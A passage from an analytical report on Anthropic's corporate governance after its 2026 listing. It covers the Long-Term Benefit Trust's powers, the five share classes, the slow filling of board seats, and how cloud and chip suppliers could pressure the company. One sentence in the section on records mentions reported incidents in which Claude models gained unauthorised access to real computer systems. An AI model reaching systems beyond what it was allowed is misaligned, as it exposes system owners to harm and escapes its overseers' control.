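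The vacancy left the board with three of the Trust's directors and three others. If each side had voted as a bloc, the Trust's directors would have won 4–3 on a full board but tied 3–3 with the seat empty. The charter at that time let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided the vote against them.

Three of the six directors could have prevented a valid board meeting by staying away, because a meeting needed four directors unless the bylaws provided otherwise. This might have stopped a merger that needed the board's approval, but not a model release that management could carry out without a board vote.

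Directors often do not vote in blocs, so this was the most the Trust could have lost from the vacancy. The trustees could also have ended the problem at any time by electing a fourth director.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus filed two days earlier, describes five classes of common stock.

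| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Trust, with one share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven); no general vote | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the company of seven co-founders, with one share | 50.1% of general votes, including votes on the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
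| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

Class T and Class F votes are counted separately. The founders can win every general vote but have no say in who fills the Trust's four seats. The Trust has no vote on the other three seats or on general shareholder proposals.

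Class N shares let business partners own a large part of Anthropic without ordinary voting power. Amazon and Google may have leverage as suppliers, but they cannot use their Class N shares to vote against the founders. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, a stake of roughly 5%, according to Lichtenberg.

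Class F was the main change at the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article, describes its aim as serving the common good while insulating the company's leaders from market forces. The Trust was also meant to provide some of that insulation. After the listing, Anthropic had two protections against shareholder pressure, one of which its own executives controlled.

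The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how the share votes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member can keep a say in the vote even after giving away 98% of their shares, and all seven have pledged to give away 80%.

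If most of the founders cannot agree, Class F splits its votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if Class A votes 60% for a proposal and 40% against, Class F does too, and the combined result is also 60–40. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome, although the founders still vote their own Class A shares.

### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

Founders who hold shares with ten votes each lose voting power whenever the company issues more ordinary shares. If they hold 1 billion ten-vote shares and there are 9 billion ordinary shares, they have 10/19 of the votes, or 52.6%. If the company then sells another 3 billion ordinary shares, they drop to 10/22, or 45.5%, and lose their majority.

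Class F carries a fixed percentage of the votes instead of a fixed number. If all the other shares have *V* votes, Class F has *x* votes, where

*x*/(*x* + *V*) = 0.501, so *x* = (0.501/0.499)*V* ≈ 1.004*V*.

If Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the founders' single share has about 10.04 billion, or 50.1% of the total. If the company doubles the number of Class A shares, the founders' share has about 20.08 billion votes, which is still 50.1%.

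On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced the price the next day, the number had grown to about 956 million. The additional 155 million shares meant that the public's 49.9% of the votes was divided among more shares, but they did not reduce Class F's share of the votes.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg. Together they hold roughly 1.7 billion, or about a tenth of the company. If all seven vote the same way, they therefore have at least about 55% of the general vote.

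A company can require more than a simple majority for some decisions. Suppose a decision needs a fraction *s* of all general votes. The founders supply 0.501 through Class F and need a fraction *f* of the remaining 0.499:

0.501 + 0.499*f* = *s*, so *f* = (*s* − 0.501)/0.499.

| Votes required (*s*) | Class A votes the founders need (*f*) | Class A votes needed to block them | Votes needed to block if Class F did not exist |
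| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two thirds | 33.2% | 66.8% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 25% |
| 85% | 69.9% | 30.1% | 15% |

At every threshold in the table, Class F doubles the number of Class A votes that opponents need. The founders' own Class A shares help them further, but to reach 85% they would still need about two thirds of the Class A votes that other people hold.

### Who can change or end the Trust's powers

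The 2023 documents provided three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Without that limit, the trustees could have increased their own powers with the consent of directors they had chosen. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third route a "failsafe", and Morley and colleagues explained that it protected stockholders against the trustees.

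The required majority was meant to rise as the Trust's powers grew. Until November 2025 it was 75% of the voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares and non-voting preferred stock, according to Longterm Wiki's record of the threshold (2026). Stockholders could instead use a route that depended on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. Reports from before Anthropic filed its prospectus put the later threshold at 85%.

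The charter in force in October 2026 contained no such override, according to loops. Class T could become ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. By default, Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would damage its special rights. loops therefore inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust had to be in its trust agreement, the contract that governs the trustees.

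The best account since the filing of who can override the Trust is from Mowshowitz, who reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees do it together. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties. According to Popular AI, the employees' Class E shares carry votes on "specified protections". This fits Mowshowitz's reading, since an override of the Trust might require a separate employee vote.

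This would make the override quite different from the one in the 2023 design, because a provision meant to protect investors from the trustees would now depend on the founders. If the rule still required 85% of all general votes, outside investors could not reach that threshold without the founders, because Class A has only 49.9%. They could block an override with 30.1% of the Class A votes. If the rule instead required separate approval from Class F and Class E, outside investors might have no part in the decision.

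How well the employees' vote protects the Trust depends on what the employees want. Many own valuable stock and would lose money if a cautious board delayed a profitable model. But those who joined Anthropic because of its mission might defend the Trust more firmly than outside investors would. Because the founders run the company, they have a good deal of influence over who works there, which makes the employees a less independent check than they might seem.

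The alliance that could override the Trust is much like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, the same groups at Anthropic could win by voting. The Trust is therefore strongest when founders and employees disagree, or when neither group cares enough about a decision to contest the governance structure.

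An override would also take time. Until it succeeded, a board majority elected by the Trust could still halt a release or dismiss the chief executive. Even if the founders got the decision reversed a few weeks later, the delay could be enough to finish a safety test or alert the authorities.

### The contracts behind the charter

Several of the contracts that determine how much power these rights give in practice were not public when loops wrote on 7 October. The most important was the trust agreement. loops presumed it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust, and thought it might contain further rules on choosing trustees.

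The second was a Voting Agreement to which the Trust appeared to be a party. loops thought it might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. For example, a clause that gave the company a say over candidates would greatly weaken the Trust's right to elect four directors.

An Investors' Rights Agreement, also unpublished, probably gave some powers to the director whom preferred stockholders elected. It matters less since the listing, because Class F holders now normally decide who fills all three seats outside the Trust's control.

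loops argued that Anthropic should publish the first two at once, and thought it might do so during the listing. For outsiders, a summary in a prospectus is a poor substitute for the contract itself, because small details, such as whether a threshold counts all shares or only the votes cast, can decide who wins.

### After most of the founders have left

Class T has no expiry date, but Class F disappears once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so five founders would have to leave. Class A holders would then decide general votes and elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

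Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic from that point, though he thinks it looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety one. "Run" is a strong word, since the trustees have no authority over management or strategy. But they would still elect most of the board, and the founders would no longer have a controlling vote.

Anthropic's board would also divide into three groups of similar size, KSL reports, with one group elected each year to a three-year term. With seven seats, the groups would probably have two, two and three members. A hostile buyer of Class A shares might need three annual meetings to win the three seats open to it, and would still hold a minority of the board.

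Staggered terms could slow the Trust down too. Under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove a director from a staggered board mid-term only for cause, such as serious misconduct. If the Trust's seats were staggered, the trustees would need a charter clause to keep their power to replace a director over a disagreement.

The founders' departure might make the Trust harder to override, because an 85% vote would require agreement among very many scattered Class A holders. If the rule required the consent of Class F, the company would need another procedure after Class F ended.

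Anthropic has also planned for the loss of Class T, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This safeguard is comparatively weak because a breach of those provisions is very hard to prove in court.

### Whether the Trust is powerless

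When AI Lab Watch suggested in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, outsiders could not check the rules under which stockholders might overrule it. The critic then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware and wrote *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which reports that the only new information of moderate importance concerned the voting thresholds.

The prospectus answers part of the criticism. In 2024 the Trust had only been promised a board majority for 2027, and now it has the right to elect four of seven directors. The Trust has some power on paper because it can choose and remove most of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Investors' power to overrule the Trust, the critics' main worry, also looks much smaller now that the founders have 50.1% of the general votes and the largest commercial partners mostly hold non-voting stock.

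But the critics were right that the Trust can be overruled. On Mowshowitz's reading, the people who can overrule it include the executives whom the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee. If the danger comes from management's own judgment, for example if the founders sincerely believe that a model is safe and most of the staff agree, this is a more serious weakness than an override by investors would be. It matters less if the main danger is pressure from shareholders, because the founders and the Trust would then be on the same side.

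AI Lab Watch's other complaint was that Anthropic had never shown the Trust could defy the company's stockholders. A prospectus cannot settle that. The clearest evidence would be if the trustees elected or removed a director against the founders' wishes and the decision lasted.

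## What the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done so far

By October 2026, three years after Anthropic announced the Trust, its trustees had elected four directors and chosen successors for most of the original trustees. They were slow to fill vacancies on both the board and the Trust. There is no publicly known case of them overruling Anthropic's management.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and four more people have joined since.

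| Trustee | Background | Served |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
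| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |

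Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at a US government institute, according to an Anthropic statement that AI Lab Watch quoted. Anthropic said the other trustees would elect replacements "in due course". The Trust then had three trustees instead of five for more than a year.

The number of trustees fell back to three in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment and the departure of Bahl and Robinson. Bernanke became the fourth trustee in July, but in August Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs then filled one of two open seats. The Trust always had at least one vacancy from December 2023 to October 2026.

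The trustees' backgrounds also changed. Most of the first five came from AI safety or charities, and two of them had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Later trustees came from national security, law, economics and physics. In 2024 AI Lab Watch was concerned that "the two AI safety experts", Matheny and Christiano, might leave without other specialists replacing them. None of the four trustees serving in late October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the kinds of expertise the Trust is meant to have.

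Anthropic defends the broader mix by arguing that AI will affect much more than technology. When Fontaine joined, Anthropic mentioned global health, international security and democratic institutions. When Cuéllar was appointed, Shah said the Trust needed people who understood competition between nations. Bernanke has run a powerful public institution through a crisis, but Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* that critics still question the Trust's structure.

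The defence has some merit, because trustees choose directors and give advice, and experience of running large institutions helps with both. But without a specialist among them, the trustees depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them which dangers to ask about. One critic suggested in a 2025 online discussion that a member of Anthropic's alignment team should report directly to the trustees, ideally as the Trust's employee, so that Anthropic could not dismiss the person.

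### Four directors, mostly late

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* set dates from which the Trust could elect its first three directors, but the Trust missed all three dates.

| Seat | Available from | Filled by | Time open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | September 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
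| Fourth, on a board enlarged to seven | Not public | Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 | Not public |
| Kreps's seat, after he resigned | May 2026 | Still vacant on 7 October 2026 | More than 4 months |

Liddell's place in the table rests on an inference. Anthropic (2026) did not say who had elected him when it announced his appointment, and loops concluded by elimination that the Trust had. Anthropic's next announcement supports this, because it said that Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority of the board. A majority of the seven directors is four, and if Liddell were not one of them, the fourth would have to be one of the two Amodeis or Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director.

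Because of these delays, the Trust's directors served about 55 of the about 93 months they could have served between September 2023 and October 2026, or 59%. These totals count each seat separately and assume that the fourth became available only when Narasimhan filled it. The Trust's directors held a majority for less than seven weeks, from 14 April, the date Popular AI gives for Narasimhan's appointment, until Kreps resigned in May.

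Under the charter, the Trust would become entitled to a board majority in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Anthropic raised the money quickly enough to bring the date forward to November 2024. The Trust reached a majority 17 months later, which was 13 months before the May 2027 deadline.

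An Anthropic employee argued in the same 2025 discussion that the charter gave the Trust a right, not a duty, to elect directors from certain dates, and that taking a few months to find the right person was fine. Another participant, a former management consultant, pointed out that a good candidate may first need to sell shares in a competitor. These explanations are reasonable for a delay of a few months, but less reasonable for a delay of 15 months.

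Filling the third seat may also have been awkward because one of the five directors would have had to leave. Under the original charter, the Trust would elect three directors, preferred stockholders one and common stockholders one. Once Hastings had joined, the board was full, with both Dario and Daniela Amodei on it. Common stockholders, who elected both Amodeis under the later charter, would have had only one seat. The board eventually grew to seven, and both Amodeis stayed. It is not public whether the trustees waited for that solution, proposed it or had no candidate.

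The vacancy in Kreps's old seat is harder to explain. He had served for two years, and loops presumed that he left because of a conflict of interest. The trustees knew that his departure had left their directors without a majority, yet they still hadn't replaced him when Anthropic was weeks away from filing its prospectus. loops thought they should "really get on filling that vacant seat".

### Whom the Trust chose

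All four of the Trust's directors had been senior executives at large companies. Kreps ran the data infrastructure company Confluent. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* emphasised his experience of building technology companies and serving business customers. On the same day, Luke Muehlhauser left the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. AI Lab Watch wished that someone focused on safety had replaced him.

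Hastings joined on 28 May 2025, according to *Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings joins Anthropic’s board of directors* (2025). Shah said the Trust chose him for his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Anthropic noted that he had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House. Narasimhan, a doctor, runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines.

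Critics in the 2025 discussion, which took place before Liddell and Narasimhan joined, thought part-time directors without expertise in AI safety were unlikely to supervise Anthropic seriously. Narasimhan's appointment partly addresses this concern, because drug companies must prove that a product is safe enough before they sell it, and a director used to that rule may ask for similar evidence about a model. KSL reports that he and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director. The Trust's directors therefore hold the board positions best placed to question a launch, though how often they have done so is not public.

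### What the trustees see and advise on

Most of the evidence about the Trust's everyday influence comes from Anthropic. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic mentioned the trustees' advisory role but gave no example of advice that changed a decision. Anthropic also has a *responsible scaling policy*, its plan for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models, and has committed in writing to give the Trust enough oversight of the policy to spot any breach. This commitment is a little stronger than a general statement about advice, because a trustee could check whether Anthropic was keeping it.

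The employee in the 2025 discussion said that Anthropic consults the trustees before changing the policy and sends them reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The employee considered this "meaningful oversight" and had seen no problems with it. The claims are specific, and an insider is well placed to know the procedure. But they come from an informal comment by someone who works for the company, and they don't cover what the trustees do with the information they receive.

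The most direct sign of the trustees' influence is also the least well documented. They reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the first release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. "Encouraged" could mean that they persuaded management to drop a plan to sell the model to everyone, which would be an important intervention, or that they only agreed with a limited release that management already favoured.

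None of these actions overruled management. Bilanz describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but there is no public example of it doing so, and no sign that it has ever removed a director. Dario or Daniela Amodei publicly welcomed each of the four directors and each of the four later trustees. This is only weak evidence of agreement, since a company is unlikely to criticize an appointment when announcing it.

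### Can trustees be independent of a company that helps choose them?

Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and are paid only for their time. They elect their own successors after consulting the company. Morley and colleagues compare this to how hospitals and similar nonprofits choose their directors. Of the five trustees the company itself chose, only Shah was still serving in October 2026.

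The 2025 discussion was mainly about what consultation means in practice. The employee called it "simply false" that Anthropic's leaders control appointments to the board, because only the trustees have the vote. The main critic accepted that the trustees had formal control but suspected that Anthropic's leaders had about as much influence over the choices as the trustees did. They disagreed about how far the trustees defer to the executives, and neither could prove their view in public.

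Candidates also decide whether to accept. Fontaine said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and the Trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took AI's dangers seriously. Someone who came away unconvinced might well have declined. Over several appointments, this would produce trustees who broadly approve of the company's leaders, even if nobody at Anthropic objected to a candidate.

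Cuéllar's move raises a different concern, which is that a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic later has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. The rule against owning shares keeps trustees from profiting from a risky launch, but it doesn't remove this incentive. There is no public evidence that it affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would reduce the temptation for others. Matheny's resignation is evidence against this concern, since he gave up his seat to prevent even a potential conflict.

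### Three explanations for the lack of conflict

The trustees may have had nothing to overrule because they agree with Anthropic's leaders. The founders set up the Trust, share its stated purpose and helped choose trustees who believe in it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to overrule management is worth *Ee*(1 − α), which falls to zero as the two sides' aims converge (α = 1). The Trust could still matter later, because the founders will eventually leave and their successors may have other aims.

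A second possibility is that the trustees influence decisions before anyone announces them. Executives who know the trustees will read the safety reports may run an extra test or drop a plan they expect the trustees to dislike, and outsiders would see only the final plan.

The third is that the trustees have little influence. They may be too busy or too poorly informed to challenge management, or they may keep quiet to protect the Trust. AI Lab Watch pointed out that stockholders would not need to use their power to override the Trust if the threat alone kept trustees from opposing them. Under the share structure described in Anthropic's prospectus, that threat would come mainly from the founders and employees.

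Three years without a public clash do little to help an outsider choose among the three explanations. Suppose someone starts out thinking them equally likely. Suppose they also put the chance of three years without a public clash at 95% if the two sides agree, 90% if the trustees influence decisions in advance, and 99% if the trustees have no influence. After those three years, they would give the explanations probabilities of 33%, 32% and 35% respectively, close to the one third they gave each at the start.

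People's conclusions about the Trust therefore depend on their starting assumptions. Ozzie Gooen, replying to AI Lab Watch, argued that few boards are very effective and that outsiders should expect little of them, particularly in extreme cases, until they see a good deal of evidence. He rejected the idea that such bodies deserve the benefit of the doubt when evidence is hard to publish. That is a sensible rule for anyone deciding whether to rely on the Trust, but it does not show that the Trust is weak. The slow elections are better evidence of weakness, because trustees determined to use their power would probably have filled their board seats sooner.

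### Records that would tell them apart

In 2023 Anthropic said its leaders were "empiricists" who wanted to see how the Trust worked before recommending it to others. Access to Anthropic's internal records would let outsiders see how it has worked as well.

| Record | If the two sides agree | If trustees influence decisions in advance | If trustees have little influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
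| Release plans from before and after trustees saw the safety reports | Trustees asked informed questions and wanted few changes | Executives made changes that trustees wanted or that they expected trustees to want | Trustees asked little, or executives ignored them |
| Drafts of the safety policy | Trustees supported the first draft | Later drafts include the trustees' objections | Trustees' comments made no difference |
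| Lists of candidates for the board | Both sides suggested similar people | Executives avoided names they thought trustees would reject | Trustees approved names that executives supplied |

The plans for Mythos would be especially useful because they would show whether a limited release was management's idea. The trustees' questions about three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, would also be especially useful. A single document could be stronger evidence than years of silence. Suppose the chance of finding an email showing that executives dropped a plan because they expected the trustees to object is 2% if the two sides agree, 40% if the trustees influence decisions in advance and 1% if they have little influence. Finding one would raise the probability that the trustees influence decisions in advance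 from one in three to 93%.

Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of this private, since release plans contain commercial secrets and safety reports may describe dangerous abilities. As a compromise, AI Lab Watch suggested letting an auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion on it. An auditor could do the same with these records. The Trust could also publish facts that reveal no secrets, such as how many hours trustees work, whether they have their own staff, and how often Anthropic has refused their requests for information.

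## What staff, investors and computing suppliers can command without a board majority

Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board, and Amazon, Google and Broadcom have none on Anthropic's, but these companies provide much of the compute and money that the two developers need. Their leverage depends on how badly a developer would suffer without them and how much they would lose by cutting it off.

### Microsoft's looser hold on OpenAI

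Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership. It said the new board had made enough progress for it to leave. Microsoft's shareholding matters more than the seat did. It was about 27% in October 2025, though it has probably fallen as other investors have come in. Amazon has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of about 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

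Microsoft announced looser terms in April 2026 that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others, as PPC Land explains. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

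OpenAI's board has also lost a formal right through successive renegotiations. The nonprofit's directors could once declare that the company had built artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work), and Microsoft's licence would not cover technology beyond that point. The licence now runs to a fixed date, and the revenue payments continue regardless of what OpenAI's technology achieves.

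Microsoft's most obvious threat would be to stop supplying Azure capacity. Products that run on Azure could fail the same day, and OpenAI would probably need months to move the largest of them. But OpenAI already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds when it signed the new terms (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). Microsoft would also be turning away a customer that has agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026).

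Microsoft would lose a lot of revenue if OpenAI left. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11%, in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. In the financial year to June, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion. 陆 (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, compares this with an estimated $34 billion of AI revenue and concludes that OpenAI may account for about 70% of it. Microsoft is trying to reduce this dependence. It has invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and in June 2026 it released seven models of its own.

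Microsoft's licence from OpenAI is a more durable advantage than its data centres because OpenAI cannot revoke it before 2032. A future OpenAI board that dismissed the chief executive would therefore still face the risk, as the board did in 2023, that staff could continue their work at Microsoft. But it could now seek help from other large companies that want OpenAI to survive.

### Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders

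*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after its listing and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the public offering, and five of them sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

Google and Amazon have more leverage over Anthropic through their funding contracts than through their shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic has blacked out the targets. A revenue target could make it harder for a cautious board to halt a profitable model, because the company might lose financing as well as sales. By the time of the listing, however,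 only $20 billion of Google's conditional funding remained, and Google converted half of that into an immediate share purchase. The remaining $10 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic raised, after costs, from the listing and the private sale.

Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and its partner in training new models. It could do great damage by cutting off Anthropic's computing capacity, but Amazon would bear much of that damage itself. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's technology over ten years, 陆 reports. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of pre-tax income outside its normal operations, mostly because its Anthropic investment had risen in value. Google has similar reasons for restraint, but its Gemini models compete with Claude, so it also has a reason to want Anthropic weaker.

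Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, about a third of the cost of a $125.2 billion, five-year lease on TPUs, the AI chips that Google and Broadcom develop together. The terms appear in KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report. Anthropic cannot take any of the loan in cash. Instead, when rent falls due, it can give Broadcom a note promising to pay later, at 9% interest, or 13% if it issues the note while in breach of the agreement. The greater danger is that certain defaults could make a large part of the remaining rent due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of the loan just when it needed the money.

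Broadcom would suffer too. Reuters expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. In October 2026, banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged another $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says Broadcom will support the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the most senior loans. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold cheaply, Broadcom might have to cover some of the lenders' losses.

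### How quickly SpaceX could leave

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has grown from $1.25 billion a month to about $3.1 billion a month, a rate that applies once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity. SpaceX expected to do so in December 2026. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (凤凰网, 2026). Musk has gone ahead with the deal despite publicly criticizing Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) observes.

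SpaceX said in its May 2026 filing that either side could end its computing contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel and then offer the same computers at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also bore a risk, because it would earn less if compute became cheap. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) recounts the exchange. At full delivery, doubling the price would cost Anthropic another $37 billion a year, and tripling it would cost another $74 billion.

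*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus rules out either company giving notice before January 2027. If the notice period is still 90 days, the earliest exit would be around April. If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find another tenant or use the computers itself. SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*), so Anthropic could also pressure SpaceX by threatening to cancel.

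| Supplier and developer | What the supplier could withhold | When the developer would feel it | Alternatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Azure capacity | At once, for products that run there | Amazon's and Google's clouds |
| Amazon, Anthropic | Cloud capacity, training support and further funding | At once for current services; later for new capacity | Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, if they have room |
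| Google, Anthropic | TPUs and up to $10 billion of conditional funding | At once for chips in use; at the next request for funding | Amazon's and Nvidia's chips; Anthropic's own cash |
| Broadcom, Anthropic | New TPU systems and loans to cover the rent | From 2027, when deliveries begin | Other chips; Anthropic's own cash |
| SpaceX, Anthropic | Nvidia chips costing about $3.1 billion a month | After notice, which neither side can give before January 2027 | Other clouds with Nvidia chips |

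The contracts show what these companies could do, but as Zinner notes, there is no evidence that any supplier has used its rights to pressure Anthropic. A supplier might also get its way in private, leaving no public evidence.

### What cash and several suppliers can protect

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors so that it can withstand the loss of a supplier. If one became hostile, Anthropic would lose part of its capacity but could move its most important work to the others. OpenAI had no comparable protection in 2023, when it relied on Microsoft for its computers.

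Anthropic is less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. Google and Broadcom are separate companies, but a problem with TPUs would affect what Anthropic gets from both. SpaceX supplies Nvidia chips, so a chip shortage at Nvidia would affect its data centres and other clouds at the same time. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that has electricity and permits. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a pause on approving new data centres. If other states adopted similar policies, every company with working data centres could charge more.

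Cash is better protection against investors. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's reserves at $131 billion before the listing. The $117 billion it then raised would bring the total to about $248 billion, leaving aside what the company has earned and spent since the first figure. No investor can credibly threaten a company with that much money by refusing to join its next funding round.

The reserve would also cover the revenue lost in a temporary halt. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If the board withdrew models that earned half of that revenue for six months, the company would lose about $17 billion, or 7% of its reserve. The idle computers could do other work, such as research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, compared with $2.4 billion on serving its customers.

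A permanent loss of growth would be more serious. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its total commitments are about $900 billion, or 3.6 times the reserve, though they extend over a much longer period. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay much of this however little computing it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

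These bills can influence a board even if no supplier ever makes a threat. Directors who delay a model for three months can draw on the reserve, but if they want to give up a whole line of business for safety reasons, they must find a way to pay for computers ordered on the assumption that the business would grow. Executives negotiate these contracts years ahead, so the contracts may limit the choices of directors who have not yet joined the board. The Trust's directors would therefore gain more by questioning a large compute contract before the company signs it than by waiting for a dispute over a model that depends on it.

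### The staff letter of 2023 and the resignations of 2026

OpenAI's staff reversed their chief executive's dismissal in 2023 by threatening to leave together, and many of them had a lot of money at stake. Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force* puts the minimum pay of technical staff at $925,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. An engineer with two years at the company would have had roughly $8 million of equity to sell in a share sale that the dismissal put at risk.

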